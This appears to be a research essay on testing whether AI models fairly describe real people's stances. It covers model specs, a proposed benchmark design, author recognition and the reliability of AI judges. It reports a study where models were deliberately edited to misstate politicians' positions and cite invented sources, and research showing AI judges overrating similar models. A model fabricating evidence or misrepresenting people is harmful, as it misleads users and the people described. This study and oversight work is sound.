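The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, writes that models should answer objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it. A user who asks for the case that the economist is a hypocrite has explicitly asked for a hostile answer, but a user who only asks where she stands has not, even if the rest of the conversation suggests that they dislike her.

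Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that the February 2025 version of the Spec already had sections on taking an objective point of view and on presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. That version instructed the model to describe significant views fairly and give each one attention according to its support, which is close to Wikipedia's rule. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so that instruction has probably survived in some form.

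Other parts of the Spec apply less directly to claims about real people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. An assistant that admits it has read only three essays is following the rule on honesty, and the economist is one of the people its answer affects. An August 2026 update, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe briefly, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why does she oppose the charge?" contains such a premise, namely that she opposes it.

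The new Spec also has a rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, against treating the model's prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If OpenAI extended this protection from users to the people they ask about, a model would not be allowed to present its prediction of the economist's stance as one she had taken.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), separates the people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as users, from third parties, whose interests Claude should only weigh. That supports treating an author's objection as something to consider rather than obey. The constitution's honesty rules go beyond fidelity by forbidding Claude to deliberately create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. But they apply only to sincere claims, so arguing a side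 at a user's request doesn't count as lying.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be able to argue for positions it doesn't hold in terms their supporters would recognise, which is very nearly Caplan's test. Claude should also give balanced information on contested questions and avoid false balance. But these rules are about positions, and someone can describe a position fairly while attributing it to the wrong person.

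Neither company appears to have published a rule on how much of a person's work a model should see before it names their overall stance, whether votes outweigh speeches, or how to treat work an author has disowned. This is partly deliberate at Anthropic, since Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, though it also credits the document with concrete tools such as definitions and examples. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* criticises the constitution for having no procedure to settle conflicts between its aims. Conflicts are also where the four standards most need further guidance.

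Written rules don't guarantee behaviour either. OpenAI found that GPT-4o followed earlier versions of the Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover the whole Spec, so compliance on descriptions of real people could be higher or lower. 林 reports that the company also acknowledges its models don't yet fully meet the October version.

The constitution itself provides a good argument for a firm rule here. Askell and colleagues accept that rules make sense where a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. People have that incentive if they can make an assistant call the economist an opponent by pasting the right three essays. A suitable rule would stop a model from naming an overall stance when it doesn't know how someone chose the excerpts, unless an excerpt contains the author's explicit verdict on the target.

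## How to test whether a model represents people fairly

If a model correctly calls the economist a supporter after reading her three critical essays, its answer may come from a clue in the essays, information about her in its training data, or a guess. One correct answer about one person isn't enough to tell which. A proper test repeats the experiment suggested earlier, which varies the excerpts while keeping the author the same, for many authors whose overall stance is on record.

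### Building the test

Suppose researchers test a model on 100 authors, 50 from the political left and 50 from the right. They could do it in six steps:

1. Choose authors with a documented overall stance on a stated target, and write down that stance and its date before running the model.
2. Make four sets of three excerpts from each author's work: one supportive, one critical, one mixed and one random.
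3. Show each set with the author's name and without it.
4. Show each of those versions with and without a sentence explaining how someone chose the excerpts.
5. In a new conversation each time, ask for the author's overall stance and the model's confidence.
6. Compare the answers with the recorded stances.

This gives 16 versions per author and 1,600 answers in all.

Some of the authors should be undecided, because otherwise the test would never penalize a model for always picking a side. Every author also needs at least three supportive and three critical passages, which excludes anyone whose writing is all on one side. The results will therefore describe authors with mixed records, like the economist, who are the easiest to misrepresent through selective quotation.

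The excerpts should be about the same length and address the same target. If the critical passages by right-wing authors are harsher than those by left-wing authors, a difference in the model's answers may come from the passages. Some critical sets should include an explicit verdict, such as "on balance I would keep the charge". Otherwise, a model could do well on the critical sets by abstaining every time.

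The explanation in step 4 might be that a user searched for the author's criticisms, or that a computer picked the excerpts at random. As the earlier calculation implies, the model should draw a much less confident conclusion from three critical passages if it learns that someone searched for them. A random draw would produce three critical essays by the economist less than 1% of the time, so the researchers will usually have to invent one of the explanations to compare the same essays under both.

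The model should choose between "supports", "opposes", "undecided" and "can't tell from this evidence". It should also give a probability for each stance, even when it abstains, so that researchers can check its calibration.

### A worked example

Here we consider only the critical and supportive sets, without names or explanations, which gives 200 answers about 100 authors. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every author is either a supporter or an opponent.

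For 60 of the authors, the model answers "opposes" after the critical excerpts and "supports" after the supportive ones. Each author's stance is the same both times, so one of the two answers is wrong. That makes 60 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Even if the model is right both times about the other 40 authors, it has 60 + 80 = 140 right answers out of 200, so its accuracy is at most 70%.

The researchers can calculate this ceiling without knowing any author's stance. But they need the recorded stances to measure the actual accuracy, because a model that labeled everyone an opponent would never change its answer and would still be wrong about every supporter.

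Suppose the model was right both times about 35 of the other 40 authors and wrong both times about 5. Then 130 of its 200 answers are right, an accuracy of 65%. If its average confidence was 90%, it was overconfident by 25 percentage points. For the 60 authors whose excerpts changed its answer, half the answers are right, so an average confidence above 50% is too high. The Brier score described earlier would penalise the confident mistakes heavily.

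Now suppose the researchers explain how they chose the excerpts, and the model answers "can't tell" both times for those 60 authors. It gets 70 of the remaining 80 questions right, or 87.5%. Had it abstained on 120 questions at random, its accuracy would have stayed at about 65%, so the improvement shows that it abstained on questions it was more likely to get wrong. A report of the test should give both the accuracy and the share of questions answered, since either figure alone could mislead.

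Selective quotation could still affect one political side more than the other without this showing in the overall figures. If the 60 changed verdicts concern 20 of the 50 left-wing authors and 40 of the 50 right-wing ones, the rates are 40% and 80%. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about 22 to 58 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 10 points, the researchers would need about 375 authors on each side. Asking more questions about the same 100 authors would not solve this, because 16 answers about one author are not independent of each other.

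### Hiding the author's name

When the author's name is removed, a model has to rely more on the excerpts and less on what it learned about the author in training. The table shows how researchers might interpret its answers about a well-known supporter, based on three critical essays that give no explicit verdict.

| With the name | Without the name | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Supports" | "Can't tell" | The model reads cautiously and adds what it remembers |
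| "Supports" | "Opposes" | It infers too much from the essays, but memory corrects the mistake when it has the name |
| "Opposes" | "Opposes" | It infers too much from the essays, and memory doesn't correct it |
| "Opposes" | "Can't tell" | The name itself misleads it |

A model with the second pattern would do well on famous authors and badly on obscure ones, which is why the test needs both.

The name of a party can also change how a model interprets a sentence. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos, first without a party's name and then with each of four party names. The models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Adding the Greens' name made "positive" 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the right-wing Freedom Party's name made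 "negative" 17.2 points more likely. In an earlier experiment, only those two names clearly affected human coders' labels, but the names of the two centrist parties also affected the models' labels.

These models are old, and using the name isn't necessarily a mistake. One statement called for "a modern and objective immigration policy", which could mean almost anything, and the party's name is evidence of what it means. Comparing the model's answers with the recorded stances shows whether a name helps. If the model is right more often with names, it is using its knowledge well. If names shift its answers towards what people in the author's party usually think, and away from the author's own record, it is stereotyping.

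Removing the author's name may not hide who wrote a text. The models in the AttriBench study seldom recognised who had written a quotation, but newer models can do much better with longer texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews of machine-learning papers. It also found the username behind 69% of comments that very active Reddit users wrote after its training data ended. Using only an author's newest essays would therefore not prevent recognition.

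Rewriting the excerpts only partly hides who wrote them. Desai and colleagues had one model disguise the style of 34 stories by authors whom Claude Opus 5.5 had rated as very familiar. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of the original stories and still identified the writer for an average of 27.5 after the rewriting. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that rewriting can also shift the position a text takes, which would spoil a test of stance.

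Recognition is easier to measure than to prevent. Desai and colleagues asked models to rate their familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the paper reviews by people it rated 0, but 76% of those by people it rated 3. Researchers could collect such ratings in a separate conversation. They could also ask the model who wrote the excerpts after it has answered the question about stance. On recent public texts, when Fable 5.2 was at least 25% confident in a name, it was right 87% of the time, so a confident guess is a good sign that memory may have influenced the answer. Results for authors the model doesn't know provide the clearest evidence of how it interprets the excerpts themselves.

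Excerpts also contain clues to who wrote them. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 social media posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and replaced the names of the leaders and parties. But a post that speaks for the government fits only the prime minister, and a keyword search marked 46% of the posts as implausible for at least one of the three leaders.

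*Poli-Bias* (2026) measured how much thorough masking helps, using texts about conflicts between countries. When the researchers replaced only the countries' names, the model GLM-4.7 could pick both countries from a list in 45% of active conflicts. When they also hid capitals, leaders and well-known places, the figure fell to 10%. But masking this much removes facts that a careful reader would use. An essay on a congestion charge, for example, is hard to interpret without the city, the price and the date.

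Yeste and colleagues also showed every post under each leader's name, whoever had written it, so that only the name changed. Before the experiment, they checked that their model recognised the three leaders and did not recognise two invented names. The test of authors could add an invented name as a third option alongside the real name and no name. If the invented name changes the model's answers, memory of the person can't be the cause, and the researchers should check whether the change comes from the gender or nationality that the name suggests.

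### Where the reference answers come from

The scores are only as good as the recorded stances they rely on. Researchers can take those stances from compiled records, parties' official statements, expert coders or the authors themselves.

In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) built the Factual Opinion Editing benchmark from records compiled by OnTheIssues, a website that uses speeches, votes and policy decisions to label American public figures as supporting, opposing or neutral on a range of issues. The benchmark contains 2,178 positions held by 261 people. A single label doesn't show how the website weighed a speech against a vote, which matters for people like the councillor who praised the congestion charge but voted against extending it.

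The benchmark would need changes before it could serve as the answer key for this test. Cao and colleagues left out neutral positions, so "undecided" is never the right answer. They also left out positions that their two small models could not recall. That made sense for their study, which tested whether someone could alter a model so that it misstated a public figure's position. But a test of reading needs those cases, because the model can't answer them from memory.

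Their results show why a test should ask for evidence as well as a label, because the altered models often stated the false position and then contradicted it. One wrote that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, then described her as an advocate of gun control who had worked on a ban on assault weapons.

The evidence a model cites can be false too. When Cao and colleagues explicitly asked an altered model for evidence, it cited a supposed article in The Guardian for the false claim that Donald Trump supports an unrestricted right to abortion. In the test of authors, the model could support its answer by quoting a sentence from the excerpts, and a program could check that the excerpts contain it.

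Official positions leave less to interpretation. Before German elections, parties say whether they agree with, disagree with or are neutral on a list of statements for the Wahl-O-Mat, a public website that helps voters compare parties. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) used the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election to check two AI tools that promised voters neutral information. They asked each tool for five parties' positions on every statement, using two wordings of the question.

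Answers from one tool, Wahl.Chat, differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases and were the exact opposite in 5.5%. Answers from the other tool, WAHLWEISE, differed in 54%. Some of the mistakes resembled the one about the economist. For example, the liberal party FDP had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat inferred that the FDP might oppose this because the party favoured climate-friendly heating and was open to new technologies.

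WAHLWEISE's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, the tool answered "agrees" or "neutral" when the question offered "neutral" as an option, but "disagrees" when it asked only whether the party agreed. Answers could also change from day to day. Wahl.Chat suggested that the Greens were against scrapping higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars, then answered two days later that it could find no clear position. A test of how a model represents authors should therefore use several wordings and repeat each question.

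The 54% figure should be read with some caution. Dormuth and colleagues counted refusals and answers such as "no clear position" as neutral, so an honest abstention counted as a mistake whenever the party had taken a side. The tools also used models that are now old, and the researchers could not reproduce all of their results a few days later. A party's answers are the best evidence of its official position, but it gives those answers to voters just before an election and may emphasise what it wants voters to hear.

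Expert coders can place an author between two extremes and take account of actions as well as words, but they can still be wrong about what the author thinks. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared coders' judgements with people's own survey answers about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. Five of the researchers acted as coders and judged the stances of 1,129 Twitter users, mostly from a single tweet on each subject.

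They almost never identified people whose survey answers were neutral. Even when the researchers left those people out, about 30% of the users marked as pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in a survey. This was partly because many users answered the surveys early in the pandemic and tweeted months later, when they had made up their minds. But people's answers to two surveys matched each other more often than their tweets matched a survey, even over similar periods, so changes of mind can't explain all the disagreement.

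Tweets about lockdowns were especially hard to code. Some parents complained about teaching their children at home but supported the lockdown itself, much as the economist criticises the price of a charge she supports. The coders often disagreed about such tweets.

Authors' own ratings avoid that problem, and for undecided people they may be the only reliable source. But people may express different views in a survey than in public. If the economist privately doubts the charge but has never published those doubts, her rating would make a correct account of her published work look wrong. At the time of the test, researchers could ask authors where they stand on the exact target and whether their published work reflects it. When an author's rating conflicts with the compiled record, researchers should report that author's results separately.

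### Comparing political sides

A model can agree with the reference answers most of the time and still favour one side in the cases where they differ. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on three issues and asked which party each of them should vote for. They compared its advice with that of a formula based on experts' ratings of the parties' positions. The two matched for just under 70% of voters, but Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 20% for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%.

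The study can't show whether Gemini misjudged the parties' positions or weighed the voters' answers differently. A model's own opinions wouldn't necessarily predict such a tilt, either. When Dormuth and colleagues asked three other models for their views on the Wahl-O-Mat statements, the models agreed with the AfD less than with any other party. Researchers therefore need to measure errors about each side directly.

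Unequal results are not always unfair. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected posts by politicians from the ruling and opposition sides in 23 countries, 100 from each side, and recorded whether models supported or opposed them. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4% of the posts from Russia's ruling side and opposed 17%, while it consistently supported 42% of the Russian opposition's posts and opposed 2%. But the two sides' posts took different positions, and a model can disagree with a post and still describe it accurately. Another model, DictaLM, never consistently opposed any side's posts, probably more because it tends to agree than because it is fair.

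Osman and colleagues also warn that individual posts can't represent a politician's full position. For the 100 authors, the test should compare how often the model gets each side's recorded stance wrong, regardless of how it evaluates their views.

### When another model does the marking

Assistants normally answer in sentences, so a realistic test would also let the model write freely. Someone would then have to read 1,600 paragraphs. Researchers often give this work to an *AI judge*, a model that marks another model's answers, but the judge may make the same mistake as the model it is marking. If it also takes three critical essays as proof of opposition, it will mark "she opposes the charge" as correct.

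*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this problem in tests with known answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They also underrated more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

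Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several judges pick the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. They then estimated how many independent judges the group was worth:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 2.85, or about 3.5, independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Adding a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two types and found that they agreed with each other more than with human labels.

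These experiments did not involve authors' stances, but the remedy is fairly simple. The judge should see only the model's answer, without the excerpts, and decide whether the answer calls the author a supporter, an opponent or undecided, or leaves the matter open. A program can then compare that label with the recorded stance, so the judge never has to work out where the author stands.

People should still label a sample of the answers, with enough from each political side and each set of excerpts to show where the judge makes mistakes. A judge might read "she thinks the price is too high" as "opposes", and so mark a careful answer as false. If it did this more often for right-wing authors, the results would show a bias that the tested model doesn't have.

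### What existing tests leave unmeasured

Neither these studies nor the experiments described earlier vary the mix of supportive and critical excerpts from one author, so there seems to be no good estimate of how often three hand-picked essays change a model's conclusion about a real author's overall stance.

The available reference answers also mainly cover politicians and parties. They have good reason to publicize their positions, and models have probably learned a lot about them. Benchmarks are less likely to include someone like an economist who writes about one city's traffic, whom models are more likely to misrepresent.

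Most of these answers reduce a position to one label at one point in time. A model could get full marks for calling the economist a supporter without mentioning that she wants a lower price. To test for such omissions, researchers could list the main conditions of each author's position beforehand and count how many the model includes. They could also add authors who have changed sides, show the model only their earlier work, and check whether it says when they held the view or presents it as current. To test recognisability, they could send some authors the model's paragraphs about them and ask whether the descriptions are acceptable.

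Researchers should also measure what readers conclude from the model's answers. A judge may mark "she criticises the price and the exemptions" as accurate, but a busy official who reads it might still conclude that she wants the charge abolished. Researchers could show the answers to people who have never read her work, ask them where she stands, and score their replies against the same records.
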